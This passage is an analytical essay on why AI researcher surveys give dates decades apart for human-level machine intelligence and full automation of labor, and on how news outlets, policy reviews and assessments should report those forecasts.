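This definition is much looser than the one for HLMI. "A wide range" of tasks can leave out many tasks, physical work isn't included, and a system can qualify whatever it costs. A researcher could therefore say that AGI already exists and still expect HLMI to be decades away. Alliancy, a French technology site, interprets the "already exists" answers as a sign of continuing disagreement over the definition and maturity of AGI.

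More than half of respondents (52.4%) also said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must hold both views. Those respondents presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

These early dates may reflect the survey's small size and recency as well as its loose definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Within each survey, the definition stayed the same, but ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and Walsh's groups differed by more than 20 years in the same month. Differences this large could hide the effect of an easier milestone or be mistaken for it.

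To measure how much a loose definition of AGI affects forecasts, researchers would have to give Cybernews's definition to a random half of one survey's respondents and ESPAI's to the other half, then ask both halves for a date in the same way.

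## What kind of disagreement the gap shows

People who give different dates for human-level machines may disagree about what will happen. They may also be giving dates for different events, or may have had no date in mind until someone asked.

In an empirical disagreement, people assign different probabilities to an event they understand in the same way. Two engineers might put the chance that a certain bridge fails this decade at 10% and 40%, and mean the same kind of failure. An interviewer can test for this by giving both people one description, asking each to explain it back, and looking for a nearer event on which they also differ. A researcher who expects HLMI twenty years earlier than a colleague does should usually also expect some earlier milestone sooner, such as a machine that can wire a house. They can then say what evidence would change their minds, and could bet on it.

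In a definitional disagreement, people appear to disagree because they use one term for different events. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for this in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*. Both people try to say what they disagree about without using the disputed term. If they find a sentence on which they still differ, and it is part of what they were arguing about, the dispute has some substance; otherwise, they were arguing about a word.

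In an old example from the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps facing him from the opposite side. His friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel until they drop "go round" and describe where he has been. They all agree that he has been north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never behind it, so they have nothing left to argue about.

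The same test works on forecasts. Suppose Farid expects full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2050 and Greta expects it by 2150. Without using the words "automation" or "occupation", we can ask both whether a company could, by 2050, build a machine that does everything a judge does in a year, without help and for less than a judge's salary. We can then ask whether every court will have replaced its judges by that date. If both answer yes to the first question and no to the second, Farid was forecasting what companies can build and Greta what courts will accept, so the hundred-year gap comes from what each takes "automation" to mean. If Greta thinks that no machine in 2050 could weigh a witness's evidence, they disagree about machines. If she thinks a company could build the machine by 2070, 20 years of the gap come from a disagreement about machines and the other 80 from the meaning of "automation".

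A person with unsettled judgement has no firm estimate until someone asks for one, and the question influences their answer. For example, most people who walk through a park every day have never wondered how many trees it has. They can still give a number, but it might have been different if the question had been different. Researchers can test for this by asking the same person again, in other words or some months later, and checking whether the answer changes even though the person's knowledge hasn't.

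The political scientist Philip Converse used repetition in this way in the 1960s, comparing the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about leaving electricity and housing to private business, answers changed as if a small group held steady views and everyone else answered at random. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on it.

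### Two researchers and two questions

Suppose researchers A and B would give these dates if someone asked them both questions:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2040 | 2090 |
| B | 2060 | 2110 |

Twenty years separate the people, whichever question they answer, and fifty years separate the questions, whoever answers them. But ESPAI gets a forecast from each person for only one milestone. If A gets the FAOL question and B gets the HLMI question, the survey records 2090 for A and 2060 for B. They seem to differ by 30 years, and A, who expects faster progress, looks like the sceptic. If they get the opposite questions, the survey records 2040 for A and 2110 for B, and they seem to differ by 70 years:

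50 − 20 = 30

50 + 20 = 70

Suppose a thousand people think like A and a thousand like B, and the software assigns the questions at random. Each group contains about as many As as Bs, so the difference between As and Bs cancels out. The HLMI group averages 2050 and the FAOL group 2100, a gap of 50 years. If every B adopted A's dates, no two researchers would disagree, but the groups would still be 50 years apart.

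In ESPAI, the same mix of researchers gave both 2042 and 2098 as dates for human-level machines, so empirical disagreement among experts can't explain the gap. Either researchers have reasonably firm views about two events that they expect to happen far apart, or the questions shape views that weren't firm to begin with.

### The spread among people who got the same question

Any disagreement among experts has to show up within a group, and the answers within each group vary enough to allow for a lot of it. In Adamczewski's tables for the fixed-probabilities form, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance range from 7 to 50 years for HLMI, a factor of about seven, and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL, a factor of ten. The median waits, 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, differ by a factor of only 3.5.

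These figures give a rough idea of how much of the variation comes from the question. If the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is then ln(50/7) / 2.07 ≈ 0.95 for HLMI and ln(200/20) / 2.07 ≈ 1.11 for FAOL, which gives an average variance of about 1.07. The medians differ by ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25. In a sample split evenly between the questions, that difference adds (1.25 / 2)² ≈ 0.39 to the variance:

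0.39 / (0.39 + 1.07) ≈ 27%

About a quarter of the variation therefore comes from which question people got, and three quarters from differences among people who got the same one.

Some of the remaining three quarters may reflect different readings of the question rather than empirical disagreement. Some people in the FAOL group may have forecast what companies could build, and others what employers would adopt. These two readings could explain the two camps that Adamczewski found in the FAOL answers, but a split between optimists and pessimists about the technology could explain them just as well.

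Answers about a single, familiar job also vary widely, even though the question leaves less room for different readings. When respondents gave the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle 70% of answers ran from 10% to 98%. Different readings of the word "task" or different ideas about which job is hardest to automate can't explain that spread. Some respondents may have been thinking of adoption rather than capability, but a large part of the spread must be either empirical disagreement or guesswork.

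*Forecasting AI Progress* found no link in its 2019 survey between when people expected human-level machine intelligence and when they expected three narrower milestones. Under the test for empirical disagreement, this result suggests that the dates involve a good deal of guesswork.

Researchers also seem not to know how far apart they are. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Yet among respondents who estimated when HLMI would be 50% likely to exist, about 30% said in 7 years or less, or in 50 or more, when the typical answer was 20. If the 671 had a similar spread of dates, at least two thirds of the outliers among them didn't think they disagreed a lot. They may regard thirty years as a moderate difference. Or they may have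 seldom compared dates with colleagues, which would be odd if they had firm views about the date.

### The case for different events

If the gap is definitional, researchers have settled views about the future. A respondent might be sure that machines will beat people at every self-contained assignment by the 2040s, and equally sure that the last human job will survive into the next century. Their answers would seem to conflict only because "every task" made them think of the assignments and "all occupations" made them think of the job.

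Respondents seem to have treated a job as more than its tasks. The best evidence is that they expected a machine that could write a good machine-learning paper to arrive before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one that could replace an AI researcher to arrive after it. Some may also have thought that full automation of labor (FAOL) required machines to be adopted, not just technically feasible.

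The account seems to require an unlikely way of reading surveys. Taken literally, the two definitions allow FAOL to come at most about a decade after HLMI. Respondents would have to be so sensitive to the words "task" and "occupation" that they forecast events half a century apart, yet miss the instructions that imply the events are close together. In the 2019 survey, a much looser definition of human-level machine intelligence produced almost the same date as the strict one, which doesn't suggest that respondents paid close attention to what the definitions meant.

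A defender could answer that close attention isn't necessary, because the word "occupations" may bring a hospital to mind, and "tasks" a benchmark. That is plausible, but it gives up part of the account. If a researcher already had separate expectations about hospitals and benchmarks, they gave two settled opinions. But if the question prompted the picture of a hospital, and the researcher based the date on that picture, the opinion was unsettled.

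### The case for unsettled judgement

The strongest evidence for unsettled judgement comes from the two answer forms, which define the event in exactly the same words. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast wait for HLMI, and no difference in meaning can explain that. Changing the event from HLMI to FAOL multiplied the wait by 3.9, or nearly two doublings. Measured in doublings, changing only the answer form therefore had an effect about half as large as the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

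Adamczewski writes in a footnote that, because the answers depend so much on the framing, purists might prefer to say that "expert opinion is undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He calls this a rather philosophical point, and thinks the practical question is whether to combine the answers.

The survey's questions about human extinction show a similar inconsistency. thezvi points out that respondents gave an average probability of 16.2% that AI would eventually cause extinction or something comparable, and 19.4% that it would do so because people couldn't control it. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. As with the two milestones, different people answered each question. But the wording changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.25, compared with 3.8 for HLMI and FAOL at 20 years. The medians of 10% and 5% exaggerate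 the difference, because hardly anyone chooses a number such as 7%. The median moved from one round number to the next because 51% of people answered 10% or more on one wording and 47% did on the other.

Round numbers are common in the forecasts of dates too, but they are only weak evidence of unsettled judgement. Someone who takes the same bus every day will also say the trip takes "about 20 minutes", however the question is worded.

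Many researchers may well have had no date ready. Someone can publish a paper on image compression at a leading conference without ever having considered when machines will replace surgeons. Grace reports that when respondents rated how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, which was for people with a particular interest in the topic. But the question was about impacts, and someone can think hard about when such machines will arrive without thinking much about their effects.

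Unsettled judgement alone doesn't explain why FAOL gets the later date every time, because people with no firm view could be pushed in either direction. The explanation also needs something that pushes them towards later dates for occupations, such as the search for the hardest job or the numbers they have just entered. The definitional account predicts a later date for FAOL, at least for respondents thinking of adoption, since adoption comes after feasibility.

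Showing researchers both of their own dates would help decide between the two accounts, because those with settled opinions should be more likely to keep both. ESPAI has never included this test. For now, unsettled judgement is the better-supported account, because the effect of the answer form is large, recurs in every round and can't come from a difference in meaning. A substantial minority may still have been forecasting two events.

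### Whether experts have a firm opinion

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar view from the 2016 survey. He noted that two essentially equivalent questions had produced dates 77 years apart, and concluded that one can hardly say AI experts have a strong opinion on the matter.

His inference relies on three assumptions: the questions are about the same event, the two groups are alike, and people with a strong opinion would give much the same answer to both questions. The first is true to within about a decade, and the random draw satisfies the second. The third is less secure, because people can hold two firm beliefs without noticing that they conflict. A cook may be certain that every dish will be ready by seven and also that dinner will be ready at eight. But even then, an expert with two such conflicting beliefs has no single firm opinion about the date.

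The inference is too broad because it covers experts in general. The 2023 forecasts imply that at least 30% of researchers held inconsistent views, but the other 70% might all have been consistent.

Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, with almost identical questions, the HLMI date became 18 years earlier and the FAOL date 66 years earlier. This is evidence that researchers became more optimistic about the pace of AI, but it gives no reason to trust either date. Blind guesses wouldn't both have moved so far in the same direction during two years of rapid progress, but answers that people make up on the spot from their impression of recent progress would move when that impression changes. Similarly, two bathroom scales that show 60 and 80 kilograms for the same person can both register a loss of five kilograms, even though at least one of them is wrong about the person's weight.

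Steady results are also weak evidence that experts have a settled view. The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although the 2022 survey drew a new sample. One would expect this from a profession with a settled view, but also from people without one who receive the same prompt. If the psychologists had repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment with new volunteers, they would probably have got similar medians, but that would not show that the volunteers knew how many African countries were in the United Nations.

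In 2023 the proportional difference between the questions was nearly as large for the 10% dates as for the 50% dates. The 10% dates were 4 and 14 years away, a ratio of 3.5, compared with 3.9 for the 50% dates. In 2022 the 10% dates were 7 and 28 years away, a ratio of 4. The 2023 gap of ten years is small mainly because both dates are close to the present, so it is weak evidence that experts agree on how soon human-level machines might come.

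The survey's organizers have never claimed much precision. Grace writes that readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates", and that the best response is often more dedicated analysis of the issues, done urgently, rather than action on the exact numbers. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer Alexander, because roughness alone wouldn't produce a gap of 69 years. If each researcher had a settled estimate and reported it with a random error, most of the errors would cancel in an average of 1,714 people, and again in an average of 774, so the two averages would be close together. A gap this large requires something that pushes many people's answers in the same direction.

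thezvi has a bolder solution, which is to take the HLMI date as what researchers believe. He thinks they were probably "thinking far more clearly about this side of the question", and would use the FAOL date only for comparison with answers to similar wordings in other years. But if the HLMI answers came from clear thinking, they shouldn't double with the answer form. They may still be the better guide for some other reason, such as their closeness to the projection from recent progress, but that would be an argument about AI and not about what researchers firmly believe.

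A commenter on thezvi's post went further than Alexander and read the inconsistencies as a sign that respondents weren't taking the survey seriously and were mostly expressing which camp they felt they belonged to. The answers about narrow tasks are evidence against this. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of AI replicating a good machine-learning paper within 12 years, researching and writing one within 19, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal within 22, and solving a famous open problem within 27. These estimates fall in a sensible order even though they came from mostly different people, since each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks.

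Researchers therefore seem to share a fairly stable sense of which milestones are harder, but to be much less sure how many years away they are. Alexander's inference holds for the number of years. Many researchers have no firm 50% date for human-level machines, but they do have opinions about AI's progress that change in response to events.

### A survey that asks about the parts separately

ESPAI puts two different questions to similar groups. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study with almost the reverse design, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). It put mostly the same questions to two very different groups, so a difference in the answers can reveal a disagreement between people. The groups were 10,980 US adults, whom the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed in August, and 1,334 Anthropic staff.

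The questions also separate issues that ESPAI respondents may conflate. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists five: what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. For capability, respondents said when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not any company would use it. Someone who doubts that employers will adopt AI quickly can say so under adoption, whereas in ESPAI's FAOL block they can express that doubt only through the date they give.

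About a quarter of Anthropic staff and a similar share of the public think AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report. For 2027, the shares are about 90% of staff and 38% of the public. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The agreement about the present is some evidence against the explanation that the two groups define the task differently. If staff had a lower standard for a scientific study than the public, they should also have been more likely to say that AI meets it today.

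Other answers need more care, because the same words can refer to different things for different people. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%. "My work" means software for many of the first group and often driving or nursing for the second, so both could be right. TecnoAndroid reports that Americans in computing, engineering and science expect 33%, and those among them who regularly use AI expect 40%. Comparing staff with that last group reduces the 47-point gap by 12 points, or about a quarter. Most of the gap remains, even though the work of these two groups is at least broadly similar.

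The groups also differ about the economy. Most staff expect US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most US workers expect 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues find the link very similar. This suggests that the groups have similar views of how automation affects jobs, and Sacher and colleagues conclude that they differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do. A question about unemployment alone couldn't have shown where the difference lies, but the correlation between answers doesn't prove that expectations about AI cause those about unemployment.

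The team used its economic model to calculate the growth in US output in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Respondents did not forecast these rates themselves. In the model, beliefs about time saved account for the largest share of the difference, and people can partly judge time saved from experience. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public say that a suitable task now takes them a quarter of the time or less.

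The samples have weaknesses. TecnoAndroid notes that Anthropic sells AI in a market where a company's value depends on such expectations. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join.

The study shows where people differ better than it shows how firmly they hold their views. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The team excluded those answers, although they came from the people most open about having no settled judgement. Staff could only skip a question. In September, Morning Consult put the questions to another 7,613 adults. Implied growth barely changed, at 5.6%, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. These were different people from those surveyed in August, so the comparison can't show whether any one person would give the same answer twice.

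## How assessments cite the surveys and how they should

Most people who use ESPAI's results never see the questionnaire. They see a date in a news story or policy review. Whoever wrote it chose which date to give, how to describe the event, and whether to mention that a second question produced a date more than fifty years later.

### What the survey team publishes

In the abstract of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues describe both events and give the 10% and 50% dates for each: 2027 and 2047 for tasks, 2037 and 2116 for occupations. Readers who stop at the abstract, as many do, still learn that the question about occupations drew much later dates.

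The abstract doesn't mention that different people answered the two questions, that the machines must also be cheaper than people, or that the team can't explain the gap. Its phrasing also makes the two forecasts sound further apart. It puts the chance of machines mastering every task at 10% "by 2027", but describes full automation as "not expected to reach 10% until 2037". Both dates are the years when the forecast probability reaches 10%, but the wording makes the first sound early and the second late.

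Further down, the team introduces its figures on human extinction with "Depending on how we asked" and gives a range, from 38% to 51% of respondents. The team could have introduced the dates the same way, since the combined forecast reached 50% in either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question was asked.

Grace (2022) gives a blunter warning in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary of the 2022 round. She reports only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which at that stage had an even chance of existing by 2059. But she immediately adds that this figure is biased because it leaves out the answers about the "conceptually similar" full automation of labor (FAOL), which had been strikingly later in 2016. Readers can tell that a combined figure would be later, but not by how much. Calling the figure biased also assumes that both questions are attempts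 to measure the same date. The post never defines HLMI, so newcomers can't tell what the 2059 date refers to.

Grace also writes that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. She means that the wait fell from 45 years to 37. The forecast date moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, and the other six years are time that had passed since 2016. Repeating "eight years shorter" next to a calendar date will mislead people about how much opinion changed.

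For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote on its blog that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades". The range is so wide because it covers both a 13-year drop for HLMI and a 48-year drop for FAOL. The title of the 2024 results gives no dates and describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts can use the word "sooner" without choosing a question because both dates moved earlier in the 2023 round. The word would not have been accurate for both in 2022, when the HLMI date was a year earlier than in 2016 but the FAOL date was 26 years later.

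### What reaches newspaper readers

Headlines have room for only one date, and writers tend to use the one for tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covers the October 2025 journal paper on the 2023 survey. "Human-level" understates the milestone, because HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The article also says at the start that researchers released the survey "this month", although the respondents had answered two years earlier. By then AI Impacts had collected the next set of answers, which moved the date to 2042.

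VentureBeat covered the same survey in 2024 under a headline saying AI had a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. The headline describes the event better, though the forecast was 23 years. The article also includes the condition that science continues undisrupted, which most short accounts would omit.

The headline of *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, from the Spanish-language news site Vive USA, says it will give the year in which AI will take control, but the article explains that the survey doesn't predict this. The article gives 2047 for tasks and, unlike many reports, also gives 2037 and 2116 for occupations. It correctly describes full automation as technically possible. But it explains the difference between the task and occupation dates by saying that jobs won't necessarily disappear as soon as machines can outdo people, and attributes this to the scientists.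 A delay in employers' use of machines can't explain the difference, because both sets of dates concern what machines will be able to do.

The 2024 results have had less coverage, but some of it is better. Portfolio gives both dates, states that the result depends on the question, and includes the team's statement that the reason for the gap is unclear. It also notes that the sample doesn't reflect the views of all AI experts.

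SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* cites the 2024 survey without giving any date for human-level machines. It is mainly about a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI labs, and it brings in the survey as a broader sample. The article is short, yet in a few sentences it gives the month of the survey, the month of publication, the rough response rate and the number of people who answered the question on extinction.

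### What reaches policymakers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for RAND, a US policy research organization. Its summary reports both dates from the 2023 survey and those from 2022, and a footnote gives the 69-year gap between the 2023 dates. This is more than most newspaper readers are told, but the review describes the two events poorly.

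The assessment's summary correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. Two chapters later, the discussion of the gap defines it as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, and attributes that definition to the 2023 survey. The definition comes from an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which also called its milestone high-level machine intelligence. The same name therefore refers to two milestones of very different difficulty.

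The substitution makes the gap look less puzzling than it is. Machines could plausibly do most professions to a typical standard decades before they could do every profession better and more cheaply. A reader of that chapter would have little reason to suspect that, under the survey's own definitions, the delay could be about ten years at most.

The summary also wrongly describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents were asked whether machines could be built. This matters because Sarma and colleagues divide AI forecasts into stages, from the first system with some capability, through its use in products, to measurable effects on society. They suggest that labour and education policy can follow the last stage, which leaves more time to prepare. An official who took that advice and then looked up the FAOL date would conclude that the economy will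 not be fully automated until about 2116, a forecast no respondent was asked to make. The 69 years would look like a prediction of slow adoption, which is a familiar idea. The same chapter recalls that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing.

Sarma and colleagues also explain the gap in two incompatible ways. In the footnote, they use it to show how much dates differ between definitions, and contrast it with framing effects within one definition, which they put at 10 to 15 years. In the methods chapter, they use the gap as their main example of a framing effect, but a framing effect requires both questions to be about the same event.

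Sarma and colleagues explain that large language models wrote most of the first draft, and that people then revised it and checked every reference. They list merged concepts and inconsistent terminology among the faults that reviewers had to correct in the drafts. The two meanings of HLMI are a fault of the same sort, whether a model or a person introduced it. It doesn't undermine their main advice to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date.

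Their comparison of forecasting methods does depend on which date they use. They report that prediction platforms and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s and that the survey gives 2047, which makes the methods appear to be converging. If they used 2116 instead of 2047, the survey would look like an outlier, most of a century later than the other forecasts. The platforms also use easier milestones than the survey, so neither comparison is like for like.

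The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts wrote for governments, uses a different source when it discusses how quickly AI could speed up its own development. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

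Readers can understand these figures without knowing any jargon, since the passage compares future progress with a period they remember and says who gave which answer. The next sentence is less clear. It says that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, because a change from 20% to 18% would be a decrease.

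The interim version from May 2024 describes in words how experts disagree about general-purpose AI, even in the near future, with expectations ranging from slow to extremely rapid progress. This description won't lead readers to confuse tasks with occupations, but it also gives them no numbers to use in calculations.

### What two professional standards require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, has a code of ethics that requires members to disclose the exact wording of a question when they release results. They must also disclose the instructions and any earlier material that could reasonably have influenced the answers, and describe the population, how they recruited the sample, how many people took part and when.

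AI Impacts largely does what AAPOR's rules require by publishing its questionnaires, but the information gets lost when other people cite the results. The rules don't bind them, but the reason for the rules still applies, because readers can't judge an answer without knowing the question. Respondents make forecasts for five occupations before they reach the FAOL question. None of the citations above mentions these forecasts, although they are among the possible causes of the gap.

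Like an AI assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has to summarize other people's findings for governments. In 2010, Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote guidance for IPCC authors on describing uncertainty. They warn that the framing of a statement affects how people interpret it. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so they recommend giving both.

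An assessment that cites the 2024 survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 should add that the same forecast gives a 50% chance that people will still be better or cheaper at some task then. The two statements are equivalent, but a headline with only the second would reassure people whom the first alarms.

Giving both halves corrects the impression an assessment makes on its readers, but not the effect the questionnaire had on its respondents. An assessment that gives both halves but reports only the HLMI question presents that result in a balanced way and still leaves out the result that conflicts with it.

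The IPCC guidance also attaches fixed terms to probabilities. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047. The FAOL forecast goes from 10% in 2037 to 20% in 2051, and a straight line between those points gives about 17% for 2047. An assessment that used the IPCC's terms would call human-level machines by 2047 "about as likely as not" based on the HLMI forecast and "unlikely" based on the FAOL forecast.

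Under a more basic rule in the guidance, authors should not express a level of confidence in a variable that is ambiguous or whose underlying processes scientists understand poorly. They should instead describe what it depends on and which indicators to watch. The arrival date of human-level machines meets both conditions.

### Four ways to report the dates

An assessment can give one headline date, both dates side by side, a single pooled range, or no dates. To see what each option does to a decision, imagine a pension agency that could spend $30 million now on a reserve scheme. The scheme would save it $100 million if machines could do all human work by 2047, and nothing otherwise. The agency should spend the money if the probability, p, is high enough:

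p × $100 million > $30 million

This means any probability above 30%. (The example ignores the delay before employers adopt the machines, which neither question measures.) The 2023 survey supports four different values of p:

| Source of the probability | Chance by 2047 | Expected saving | Spend $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI forecast | 50% | $50 million | Yes |
| FAOL forecast | About 17% | $17 million | No |
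| Adamczewski's pooled forecast | Just under 20% | Just under $20 million | No |
| Plain average of the HLMI and FAOL forecasts | About 34% | $34 million | Yes |

If the scheme cost $10 million, all four would justify it, and at $60 million none would. The gap matters to this agency only if the price is between about $17 million and $50 million.

#### One headline date

People remember a single date, and there are decent reasons to make it the HLMI date. More than twice as many people answered that question in 2023, the result hardly depends on extrapolation, and it is closer to the team's projection from recent progress. The HLMI date is also earlier, which makes it safer for anyone preparing for dangerous capabilities, because preparing too soon usually does less harm than preparing too late.

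But the agency would approve the scheme without knowing that another group of the same researchers had given an answer that would have led it to reject the scheme. Citing a single date also lets writers choose the result they prefer. Someone who wants urgent regulation can accurately cite 2042 from the latest survey, and someone who thinks the worry is overblown can just as accurately cite 2098.

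#### Both dates side by side

With both dates, the agency can see that its decision depends on which survey question it uses. It can then look for a cheaper scheme, or one that it can begin now and expand later. An agency whose scheme cost $10 million could ignore the gap between the dates and go ahead.

Readers who see both dates may explain the gap for themselves and get it wrong. Vive USA and Sarma and colleagues report both dates but wrongly attribute the gap to deployment or the disappearance of jobs. Readers may also treat 2042 and 2098 as the ends of an uncertainty range, or average them and plan for 2070. Neither is justified, because the dates are medians of separate forecasts, and each forecast leaves a 50% chance that its milestone comes later than its date or never.

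#### One pooled range

An agency that needs a single number would rather have one curve than two. Pooling also keeps the answers of the 774 people who forecast FAOL in 2023, which a headline based on HLMI leaves out. If the two questions are about the same event, and one produces dates that are too early while the other produces dates that are too late, the errors will partly cancel. Adamczewski also recommends shading the middle half of the individual forecasts, so that readers see how much researchers disagree as well as the combined curve.

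If both questions err in the same direction, though, pooling gives a worse answer than the better of the two questions. Nobody knows whether they do. The pooled figure also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Adamczewski's curve, which takes the median of the individual forecasts, doesn't reach 20% until 2048. A plain average that counts the two groups equally gives 34% for 2047, and one that counts every respondent equally gives about 40%, since more people answered about HLMI. The agency would reject its scheme using Adamczewski's method and approve it using either average, but a reader who saw only the pooled curve wouldn't know that the decision depended on the method.

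His curve covers only the 2023 answers, so anyone who wants a pooled range for 2024 would have to calculate a new one.

#### No dates

The IPCC's rule about ambiguous variables supports leaving the dates out, and so does much of the advice in the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues argue that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. A government can observe such events and act on them without deciding whether researchers believe 2042 or 2098.

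They also point out that a government can't tell from a probability alone what its own actions would change. The chance of some event could be 20% whether a given policy would halve it or make no difference.

But some decisions can't wait for a trigger. The pension agency has to decide about its scheme now, and a medical school that admits students this year is training people who will work into the 2060s. If an assessment gives them no dates, they will probably use one they have seen in a headline. They will also miss the useful evidence that in 2023 both groups' forecasts gave at least a 10% chance by 2037, well within the working life of today's students.

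Giving both dates is the best of the four policies for a general assessment, provided the text also guards against misreading them. It loses less information than a single date or a pooled curve, and readers can still calculate a pooled figure or ignore the dates. The assessment can also include the warning signs that Sarma and colleagues recommend. A technical appendix could add a pooled curve, as long as it states the averaging rule and shows the results under a different rule.

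### A model paragraph

An assessment could report the 2024 survey like this:

> In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. A randomly chosen group forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2042. Others first answered questions about particular jobs, then forecast when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2098. In each forecast, the remaining 50% covers later dates and never. Both questions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. The survey team does not know why the two dates are 56 years apart.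 Individuals also disagree widely. In the 2023 survey, among those who gave a year for a 50% chance, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away for tasks and from 20 to 200 for occupations. That survey's combined forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The month comes first because a reader who saw only the publication year, 2026, would assume that respondents knew about that year's AI systems. Including the venues and the response rate makes readers less likely to mistake 1,580 people for the whole profession or for the staff of the leading AI companies.

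The definitions of both events appear in full, without the names HLMI and FAOL. An abbreviation would save a dozen words, but it lets readers fill in a definition they remember from elsewhere, as happened with Müller and Bostrom's. The choice of definition can have practical consequences. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

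Without the phrase "picked at random", readers might suppose that optimists had chosen one question and pessimists the other, or that each researcher had given both dates and saw no conflict between them. The short clauses about science and about particular jobs disclose differences between the two questionnaires, as AAPOR's code would require, and an attentive reader can see from them that more than one word changed.

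The sentence about employers is for labour policy planners, who might otherwise read 2098 as the year the last jobs disappear. Adoption could take much longer, or the machines could arrive much sooner. The sentence about "later or never" applies the IPCC's advice on framing to both dates.

Saying that the cause is unknown matters most for readers who would never think to ask. People who see two dates without an explanation tend to supply one, and slow adoption comes to mind first. The paragraph does not claim that the dates conflict, because that conclusion depends on an argument about what counts as a task. An assessment with more space should present that argument separately, so that readers can accept the figures and still reject the interpretation.

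Reporting the individual answers keeps readers from mistaking 2042 and 2098 for the limits of expert opinion. An assessment with space for a chart should shade the range of individual forecasts and label it clearly.

The 10% dates are for planners, such as governments, who need to prepare for an early arrival and so care more about a one-in-ten chance in the near future than about the year when the odds become even. The paragraph labels these dates and the individual answers as coming from the 2023 survey so that readers don't combine a 10% date from one survey with a 50% date from another into a single curve that no group of respondents produced. An assessment that has the corresponding 2024 figures should use those instead.

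A headline or summary table without room for 200 words can still give the most important part in one sentence: "AI researchers' combined forecast gives machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042, or every occupation by 2098, depending on which question the researchers were asked."
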